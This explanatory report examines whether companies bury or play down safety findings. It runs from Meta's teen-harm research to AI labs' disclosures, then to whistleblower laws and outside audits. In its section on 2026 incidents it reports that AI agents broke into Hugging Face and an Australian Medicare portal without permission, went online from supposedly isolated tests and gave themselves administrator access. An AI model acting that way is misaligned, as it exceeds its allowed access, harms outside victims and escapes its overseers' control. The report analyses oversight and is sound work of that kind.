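| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | About 13% |

The most famous figure, "one in three," came from a small sample. The survey reached 22,410 users in six countries, according to Digital Wellbeing, a website that republished the slides. But Facebook wrote in its notes on the slides that fewer than 150 teenage girls had answered the questions about body image, and only girls who had already reported a problem got those questions. One in three is therefore fewer than 50 girls. Even if the sample had been random, 150 answers would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 25% to 40%.

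The figures on suicide were weaker still. The newspaper had reported that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. Those percentages came from 16 of the roughly 2,600 teenagers the researchers surveyed, according to NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens* (2021). Candice Odgers, a psychologist, told NPR that most teenagers will say social media harms them if asked, although her study found almost no link between their use of it and measures of distress.

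These caveats are good reasons not to conclude that Instagram causes depression, but they don't justify keeping the research from senators who had asked for it. Facebook could have sent the slides with the same caveats, as it did fifteen days after the article appeared. The company also had bigger studies. According to a summary by the campaign group Fairplay, Facebook surveyed 50,590 people in ten countries in February 2021, and 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram. That figure measures how common the comparisons are, not how much harm they do.

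A company can withhold a finding that is too weak to prove what its critics claim. The example of the 50 girls suggests that a leaked AI safety test may not settle whether a model is dangerous.

### Project Mercury

A stronger study did not become public for about five years. In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They then reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to internal documents described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The Instagram researchers had asked teenagers to judge the app's effect on themselves, but the Mercury researchers changed what people did and measured how they felt.

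The public learned of the study in November 2025, from unredacted filings in a lawsuit that American school districts had brought against Meta and other companies. The districts' lawyers had obtained the documents through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records. They alleged that Meta called off further work instead of publishing the result (Carrier Management, 2025). They also alleged that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

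Stopping a study after an unwelcome early result may suggest that a company is avoiding an answer, but it can have an innocent explanation. Stone said that Mercury was a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects. Someone who believes that Facebook is bad for her may report feeling better after a week without it because she expected to. According to Legal Reader, Stone said the pilot had failed to solve this problem, "and that is the reason this study did not continue".

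That is a real weakness in the method, but it is a stronger reason to describe the result cautiously or try a better design than to say nothing for five years. In January 2024, Zuckerberg (2024) told the Senate that existing scientific work "has not shown a causal link" between social media and worse mental health in young people. He cited a National Academies review of more than 300 studies. The reviewers could not have considered Meta's unpublished study, though one short pilot would probably not have changed their conclusion.

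### The virtual reality researchers

Six current and former Meta researchers went public in September 2025 with the more serious charge that the company's lawyers had prevented, altered or destroyed safety research, including research on children's safety in virtual reality. They gave Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate subcommittee.

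Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, wrote that after Haugen's disclosures Meta began assigning researchers on sensitive subjects a lawyer who had to approve their plans, data and reports. In one of his first VR studies, 44% of users said they had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks. Much of this was rudeness, which 39% reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. He said that Meta told him not to write that the harm was specific to its products, and that it then removed questions about psychological harm from his later research because the answers were too "risky" to know.

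In Germany, he interviewed a teenage boy who described sexual propositions from strangers on Meta's headsets. His supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report left out the specific allegations, according to a Washington Post story relayed by PBS News (2025).

In 2022, eight years after buying the headset maker Oculus, Meta hired Cayce Savage as the first researcher assigned to study whether its VR software was safe for children. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, told senators that she had seen children bullied and sexually assaulted in VR. She could not say what percentage of children this happened to, because "Meta would not allow me to conduct this research". The motive she gave was that if Meta acknowledged having users under 13, it would have to remove them to comply with children's privacy law, and would then have fewer active users to report to shareholders.

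Meta called the allegations "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and wellbeing in VR since 2022, had no blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that its lawyers never edited results. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, Sattizahn (2025) replied that nobody had alleged a blanket ban, that he and the other five had carried out many of those studies themselves, and that lawyers had edited the results of nearly every report he published after Haugen came forward. The number of studies doesn't settle the dispute, because lawyers could have approved all 180 and still removed the most awkward questions.

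Meta neither confirmed nor denied that the German recording was deleted. It said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Sattizahn answered that the mother had consented, and that his team had not interviewed the younger child or collected anything that could identify him or her. Outsiders can't judge whether the recording identified anyone without hearing it, and it no longer exists if Sattizahn's account is right. Privacy law doesn't obviously explain why the written report had to omit an anonymous account of what happened.

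The documents make some of these claims easier to check than others. Sattizahn could refer senators to numbered exhibits on children sharing their parents' headsets. An order to destroy evidence leaves fewer records, so checking that claim may depend on the accounts of people who heard the order.

Some whistleblowers may also have lost their jobs for speaking up. Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Meta about an allegation that it had recently fired two anonymous whistleblowers who had cooperated with the committee. He invited the company to correct him if it disagreed.

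### What juries did with the documents

Two American juries ruled against Meta within two days in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered the company to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. AP (2026) reported that the violations included hiding what Meta knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about their effects on children's mental health. Jurors examined internal correspondence and reports, and considered whether specific public statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and another executive had misled users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anyone alleging that an AI company withheld a finding would have to make much the same comparison between internal records and public statements.

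The next day a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to Kaley, a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges in landmark social media* reports that the jurors found Meta and Google knew their platforms could harm minors and failed to warn users adequately. The jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* links the verdict to years of internal documents, most of them from Meta, including the slides Haugen brought out.

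The verdict was not unanimous, and Meta appealed it in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta maintains that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app. It also said it would appeal in New Mexico. Another large trial of Meta began that August, with possible damages of up to $1 trillion (Hutchinson, *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, 2026).

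### Two cases without a hidden study

Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google is an early and famous case of a company suppressing AI research, but it concerned what staff could say under Google's name, not an internal finding she was trying to reveal. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru had resigned, while she said the company had fired her. The paper, published in March 2021, made a new argument based mostly on published work about the models' energy use, the biases in their training data and the risk that fluent text would mislead readers.

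David Evan Harris testified to the Senate in 2024 about his time at Meta and the incentives that lead companies to neglect safety work. He did not present a suppressed study.

| Case | Was there a finding? | Did a document leave the company? | What had the company said? | What followed in law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram research | Yes, from small and unrepresentative samples | Yes, through Haugen | Effects on teenagers were probably "quite small" | Evidence in the Los Angeles trial; Meta has appealed |
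| Project Mercury | Yes, from a pilot | Yes, through discovery | Science had shown no causal link | Part of the school districts' lawsuit |
| VR research | Yes for users in general; researchers say Meta blocked a count for children | Yes, thousands of pages to Congress | It supported research on young people's safety | Senate hearing and follow-up questions |
| Gebru's paper | A new argument, mostly from published work | The paper itself, published in 2021 | The paper ignored relevant research | No verdict |
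| Harris's testimony | No | No | No particular statement was in dispute | None |

### Why frontier labs have yielded fewer such documents

No former employee has brought out a comparable document about a dangerous ability in an AI model. The obvious possible reason is that nobody has hidden such a result, but there are several others.

Confidentiality is part of what makes AI safety research harder to leak. Facebook's Instagram research was confidential too, but the slides were on an internal message board where a product manager from another team could find them, and they contained little that a competitor could use. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus may reveal how the developer built the model or how to make the virus, so an employee worried about safety would have her own reasons not to give it to a newspaper. These obstacles would exist even at a lab that was not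 suppressing findings about risk, because it would still have trade secrets and dangerous test questions.

The timing of the harm matters at least as much. Meta's researchers could survey people who had already had bad experiences, and Kaley could sue over hers. Project Mercury became public because school districts claimed that existing products had harmed their students. Nobody can sue yet over a loss of control that hasn't happened, so no lawyer can demand a lab's records about it. Musk's lawyers did obtain internal documents from OpenAI, but for a case about a charity. The lack of lawsuits over loss of control would also be the same whether or not the labs had buried anything. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack may be different, because it concerns damage that AI agents have already done.

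AI risk is also hard to measure. The figure "one in three teen girls" had its faults, but a senator could understand it and a newspaper could print it. Toner found that AI testers lack agreed methods, so even at an honest lab, a tester may get an ambiguous result that her colleagues interpret differently, and a leaked page of it might persuade nobody.

Finally, the labs publish some alarming results themselves, such as OpenAI's on o1 and biological threats. This leaves less for a whistleblower to reveal, and a company that hid nothing would do the same, but it doesn't show that a company publishes all its results. Facebook had already published research on how people compare themselves with others on social media, as it pointed out in its notes on the leaked slides, but it still kept the slides from the senators.

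All of these reasons would make documents scarce even at an honest company, so the lack of documents is no evidence of a cover-up. It is also only weak evidence against one, particularly so soon. The Instagram findings took about two years to reach the public with a determined insider's help, and Project Mercury took about five with the help of a lawsuit. At the slower pace, a result that a lab buried in 2024 might not become public until 2029.

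## Whether companies play down risks from their own systems

Facebook's slides did so much damage because readers could compare them with what its executives were saying at the time. The same comparison can show whether an AI company's public statement about a risk sounded more reassuring than its internal view. Both have to concern the same risk, so a chief executive's fears about superintelligence don't show that a reassuring system card for this year's chatbot plays down the chatbot's risks. They also have to date from the same time, because a company can't play down a risk it hasn't learned about yet.

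Testers are supposed to list whatever might go wrong, so almost any public summary will sound calmer than their notes, and some difference in tone means little. If testers found that a safeguard failed in one attempt out of ten, a company would be playing down the risk by omitting that figure and calling the safeguard "robust", but not by reporting the figure in bland prose.

### Four risks compared

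In his written testimony for the May 2023 Senate hearing, Altman said OpenAI believed the benefits of the tools it had released "vastly outweigh the risks". He covered disinformation, children's safety, jobs and security, but not extinction. He went further in person, telling the senators that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Two weeks later he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

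Altman could have believed both things, since he was defending existing tools in the testimony and worrying about future ones in the statement. In the written testimony, he also asked the senators for licensing or registration of the most capable models, which suggests he wasn't trying to persuade them that the technology was harmless. But a senator who read only that testimony would not have learned how bad he thought the worst case was.

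| Risk | What the company said | What is known of the internal view | Did the public get a safer version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Altman left extinction out of his written testimony and signed the statement on it two weeks later | Many staff took the danger seriously, and some thought it near | Not about whether the danger exists; possibly about how near it is |
| Help with weapons | OpenAI reported worrying results in the system cards for o1 and GPT-5 | No worse result has come to light | No sign of it |
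| Theft of models | Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had "strict internal security controls" | Staff had heard about a break-in a month earlier, and Saunders described serious weaknesses | Yes |
| Harm to users | Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's mental health problems | OpenAI's tests showed better answers, but it published no earlier count of users in distress | Unclear |

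Altman's and Saunders's accounts can be compared most directly on theft. Altman wrote that OpenAI's security programme took potential insider threats into account, and that the company had built controls to prevent and monitor the theft of models and data. Saunders swore that engineers could have stolen GPT-4, but he gave no dates. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because the controls may have come later or may have existed but been weak. Altman also said OpenAI aimed to make its security programme "as transparent as possible", though its executives had kept the break-in from the public.

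The evidence on weapons suggests that companies do not play down the risks. *New GPT-5 Launch Exposes Australia's AI Safety Deficit* (2025), an EIN Presswire press release calling for regulation, relays OpenAI's warning that GPT-5 might give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI also acknowledged that people might find new ways around the model's safeguards after release. Alexander Saeri, a researcher quoted in the release, objected that nobody should identify catastrophic risks without putting proportionate controls in place. He was objecting to the sale of the model, and his objection depended on OpenAI having described the danger.

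### Open alarm and GPT-2

Executives have spoken openly about the risk of catastrophe for years. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies want the public to think AI is safe.

But a general warning about future systems does a company little harm, and it can make the technology sound impressive. In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. Many academics thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). OpenAI released a partial version and, some months later, the whole model.

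In March 2025 OpenAI explained that episode differently. In a post on its approach to safety, it linked its caution over GPT-2 to a belief that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. On that view, developers had to practise for the jump by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI said it now expected gradual progress, in which a company can learn from each release.

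Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI five months earlier and had taken part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the model's history. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was fully consistent with iterative deployment and had not depended on expecting a sudden jump. He thought the post set up a burden of proof under which the company would act on a concern only if it had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and would otherwise "just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

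Brundage is well placed to explain why he and his colleagues were cautious in 2019, though others at the company may have had a sudden jump in mind. OpenAI's post partly supports him, since it also says the company withheld GPT-2 over "concerns about malicious applications". Nobody is still worried about GPT-2 itself, but his criticism concerns the case for caution. If he is right, OpenAI made its earlier caution look like a mistake just as it was defending a faster way of working. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that OpenAI hadn't shown its new standards were better than the old ones. He added that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, which may not be true of OpenAI's models.

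### Persuasion drops out of the framework

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework and stopped assessing its models before release for the risk that they could manipulate people, for example by producing effective propaganda or helping to swing an election. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would handle the problem through its terms of service, restrict the use of its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and watch how people used them after release.

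OpenAI announced the change openly, and there is a respectable argument for it. An AI safety researcher with no ties to the company told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to measure before release and vaguer than the risk that a model helps with a chemical or biological attack. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks from their frameworks just as their models came closer to posing them. She had some reason to worry, because OpenAI had rated persuasion "Medium" in the GPT-4o system card, higher than any other category tested under the framework.

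After the change, OpenAI no longer requires an internal assessment of persuasion risks before a launch, so there may be no assessment to compare with what it tells the public. That week, OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The new framework also dropped the requirement for safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions with extra training for a particular purpose. Steven Adler objected to this and accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

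OpenAI also relaxed its promise not to release a model above "Medium" risk. It now said it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI disclosed these changes in writing, but a reader who remembered only the older promise would think its products safer than the policy now guaranteed.

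### How long companies took to disclose incidents

How long companies take to disclose an incident is easier to measure than the tone of their statements, and measuring it doesn't require leaks. In 2026, AI agents from at least four companies got into other organisations' computer systems during training or testing. A dash in the table means the cited press accounts give no date or name.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told the victim | When the public learned | Who disclosed first |
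|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Early signs from late May; its own responsibility on 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 or 12 August | 10 September | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | — | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
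| Meta | — | — | — | By 26 August | Meta |
| Google and three companies | May | — | — | By late September | — |

The first two rows rest on OpenAI's own accounts and on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, so they are much better supported than the rest. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure and its dates. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions Meta's incident in a single line, and the May date for Google comes from the Ukrainian news site Bzh.life. This evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI was slower than its competitors.

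Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. It seems much more likely that OpenAI didn't know about its role earlier than that it concealed it.

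OpenAI was slower to disclose the warning signs it had missed. In late May, an internal team saw agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. OpenAI (2026) mentioned neither event in its first account, on 21 July, and wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". It disclosed both on 26 August and conceded that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner.

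The July description sounded safer than what some employees had already seen, but whoever wrote it may not have known this. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how far the agents' unauthorised communication had gone, and it called its first account preliminary. The company may have published a misleading statement because a weak internal process left it badly informed. If an email from late July showed that the drafters knew about the May sighting, that would mean the company withheld the finding.

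On 28 July OpenAI made another accurate but narrow statement, that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report, as Axios summarised it, disclosed that an internal model from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, had given itself administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The August disclosure would have been more useful to a customer waiting for Astra, but the date on which OpenAI learned of the incident is not public.

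Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their assignment therefore left out the warnings of May and June, and the information available to readers about who saw those warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI did present the attack as serious, calling it unprecedented and later a "warning shot". It also warned that models it had already built could find and exploit security weaknesses across several computer systems without adequate safeguards.

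### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the incident for about a month before it told the government agency affected. During an internal exercise on 18 June, an agent assigned to research public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency, Services Australia. OpenAI found out in a later review of old training and testing records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which relies on the tabled documents, says OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed the agency on 10 September.

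That makes 84 days, the figure the Australian government criticised. OpenAI did not notice for the first 54 days, which is a failure of monitoring. Only the remaining 30 days, when it could have warned the agency, are relevant to a charge that it played down the risk.

Jason Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. But OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed personal information or credentials. In a later statement, published by late September and reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), it said the model had retrieved credentials, though not individual patient records.

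If someone at OpenAI had already seen this when the email went out, the company gave a false assurance about its own system. If they found it later, the company had spent 30 days checking and still got the facts wrong, which weakens the excuse for waiting. In the meantime, on 18 September, Australian officials told their minister in writing that there was no evidence of access to credentials, and rated the incident "low impact".

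The company also chose a low-key way to report the breach, describing a "security vulnerability" in an email to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day. The email did say that an OpenAI model was responsible. Kwon said staff thought of it as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical people, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is plausible for a security team, but Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays Guardian Australia's reporting in Romanian. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

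On 16 September OpenAI published reports on six other cases of misbehaving models and did not appear to mention Medicare. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests this is because OpenAI publishes cases involving outside organisations more slowly. By that week the Australian government wasn't eager for publicity either. On 18 September a Services Australia official wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach at the United Nations. OpenAI is therefore not solely to blame for the public's wait after 10 September.

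The best argument against deliberate concealment is that OpenAI could probably have kept the breach secret. Kwon agreed at the inquiry that it might never have become known if the company had not sent the email. OpenAI was also spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for similar cases, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents, though only a few of those organisations have been named publicly.

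OpenAI has since reported a newer incident to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, and says it now warns victims before it fully understands what happened. It made that report in the week before Kwon appeared in parliament, when it had a strong reason to be prompt. Mandatory reporting, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome, would show whether the company stays this prompt under less scrutiny.

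### Dangerous models and weak controls

OpenAI has been more willing to say that its models are dangerous than that its controls are weak. It told the public that GPT-5 might help a novice make a weapon, but it spoke confidently about its security after a break-in and about the isolation of its agents after they had already gone online. This makes commercial sense, because a dangerous model is also a powerful one, which investors may like, while a failure to keep out intruders or contain its own agents impresses nobody.

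The evidence supports the charge that OpenAI has overstated how well it controls its systems and has been late to tell victims and the public about failures. It doesn't support the charge that companies deny catastrophic risk, and no public evidence shows that a company understated a test result about weapons. Jacob Coxon says executives give lower odds of disaster in public than in private, but nobody has produced a dated private estimate to compare with a public one, so the question remains open. Most of the available comparisons concern OpenAI, so they are a poor basis for judging Anthropic, Google or Meta.

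## Which channels could bring better evidence

Outsiders learned about the GPT-4 test in India from a newspaper interview, the 2023 break-in from another press report, and the Medicare breach from Australia's prime minister. The right-to-warn signatories wanted employees to have safer ways to report such events. Legislators have since created some, and companies have begun to let in outside evaluators, who can find a problem even if no employee complains.

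### What became of the four demands

The signatories first asked companies to stop silencing people who criticise them over risk. OpenAI released former staff from its non-disparagement terms in 2024, and Anthropic said it would not enforce its own against anyone raising safety concerns. California's SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from signing contracts that stop certain safety staff from reporting a catastrophic risk to the authorities. None of this helps a former employee who wants to publish a critical essay containing information covered by her confidentiality agreement. Outsiders also know much less about the contracts at Google, Meta and xAI than about those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

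The demand for an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body has made more progress. OpenAI had a hotline before the letter appeared. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to run an anonymous internal channel for staff who work on severe risks. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in a report, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet the definition, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, though newer models have probably brought in others. The signatories wanted anonymity that employees could verify, but the law requires only a "reasonable" process and doesn't set up an independent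 expert body.

Laws can't create a culture of open criticism, and the evidence that AI companies have one is mixed. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger publicly backed a departing critic and kept his job. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues now worry that someone will search their personal phones for messages to third parties. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, people who fear such searches will hesitate to use any channel.

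American law has made no progress on the demand that companies not punish people who go public after other routes fail. SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, and the main federal bill would add reports to Congress, but neither protects someone who gives the same facts to a newspaper. No lab appears to have adopted the principle on its own.

### Why risky conduct often falls outside the law

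Whistleblower law developed in response to crime and fraud. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley after Enron and Dodd-Frank after the 2008 financial crisis. Sayidali and colleagues explain that private employees still mostly need to report a particular kind of wrongdoing to get protection. One federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. California's general law protects employees who report a violation of law, but not contractors, while New York's law is broader.

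In the hypothetical lab whose virus test needed three weeks but got four days, the law protects an accountant who reports faked sales figures. It may not protect a tester who reports that the test was cut short, because no statute set the test's length.

Saunders raised a more practical problem at the 2024 Senate hearing: employees didn't know which part of the government would understand their concern or could act on it. Mitchell had taught herself the difference between whistleblowing and breaching a confidentiality agreement, and she wanted an agency that a worried employee could call with a hypothetical question. Luskin (2024) transcribed the exchange in *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry*.

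Like California, legislators elsewhere can protect reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. They can also outlaw some of the risky conduct, as California did, so that the older protections for reporting lawbreaking apply to it.

### SB 53, the federal bill and the European route

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and requires large ones to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Any employee can therefore report a misleading claim or a failure to follow the framework as a violation of law, which LawAI describes as a first. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that lies about a finding can face a penalty of up to $1 million, but it probably faces none for never running the test that would have produced the finding, unless its framework promised that test.

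Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of serious incidents may also report a danger when nobody has broken a law, though a court may have to decide who that includes. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The danger must also be so large that, on a strict reading, an employee who foresees 49 deaths could not report it under this rule.

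| | SB 53 (in force) | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee about violations; certain safety staff about dangers | Current and former employees, and contractors | Workers, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work |
| About what | Violations, or a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Violations of federal law on AI, security vulnerabilities, or a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act |
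| To whom | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Managers, regulators, the attorney general, Congress | The company, the authorities and, as a last resort, the public |
| Remedy | Court orders, damages and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and other damages | Set by each country, with the burden of proof on the employer |

SB 53 makes it fairly easy to bring a retaliation case. An employee only has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But the state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The public may also learn little from the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general will publish only anonymised,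 aggregated information about them, starting in 2027.

The federal bill would cover more people and smaller dangers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support it but object to a clause that protects a report of danger only if the company failed "to appropriately respond". An employer could defend itself by citing any response, even a cosmetic one. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and to protect the staff of outside evaluation groups.

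Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Legal 500 reports that Senator Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and that it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation under the new Democratic majorities.

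European law comes closest to meeting the signatories' fourth demand. Under the directive, someone may go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not taken proper action, or immediately in an emergency. The directive also protects relatives, which matters because, as LawAI notes, spouses often both work in AI. But it covers only breaches of law, and a researcher in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce against an American employer.

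### Checks that don't need a dissenter

An auditor can compare a company's promises with its records without waiting for a complaint. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require them nationally. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's first draft would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Lau and colleagues relay a report that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, has since revised it to override only weaker state laws. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News) reports that OpenAI supports the audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

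In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both pledged, without waiting for a law, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that evaluators had often tested only the finished model shortly before release, too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face attack.

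Anthropic has done more to keep its pledge. Since October, six people from METR have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. These terms followed negotiations in which Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, Reuters had reported.

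Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. But Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such commercial ties.

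OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors are narrower. thezvi welcomed them but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a voluntary accord signed at the White House and did not mention the pledge.

### Two cases run through each channel

The 2022 India test is a useful example for judging these channels, because Microsoft has admitted skipping the safety board's review. GPT-4 was probably too small to fall under SB 53, so the example here assumes that the same thing happened today with a larger model.

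An insider's accusation can be sincere but wrong. Suppose a tester sees a log in which a model's instructions for growing a virus are marked correct. The system card doesn't mention the result, so she concludes that managers buried it. In fact, the grading program had marked wrong answers as right, and two biologists had corrected the score before the company published the card.

| Channel | Would it have revealed the India test? | Could it clear the company of the false accusation? |
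|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | To managers and directors, but not to the public | Few outsiders would trust the company's own inquiry |
| California's attorney general | Only if the developer's framework promised to review a partner's launches | Officials could check, but might not publish the answer |
| Federal bill | Probably not: no clear federal violation or substantial danger | It would protect the tester, but an agency would still have to investigate |
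| European route | Probably not, since the test took place in India | Regulators could request documents if the model was on sale in Europe |
| Yearly audit | Yes, if the auditor compared launches with approvals | Yes, if the auditor examined this test |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes, if the assignment included partners' launches | Yes, with published reasons |
| Newspaper | Yes, in June 2024 | Readers would have only the company's denial |

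The whistleblower laws would not clearly have protected someone who reported the India test. Rosie Campbell, who testified about the test, did not think the model posed a huge risk, so the test would hardly count as a catastrophic danger. Comparing launch dates with approval dates would have exposed it.

Random audits are less likely to catch a problem that has happened only once. Suppose a lab makes 50 launches and outside trials in a year, and an auditor checks ten of them at random. If staff skipped the review ten times, the auditor has about a 92% chance of finding at least one case. If they skipped it once, the chance is 20%. An employee who tells the auditor which file to open can make finding it nearly certain, so audits work best when employees can also report problems under protection.

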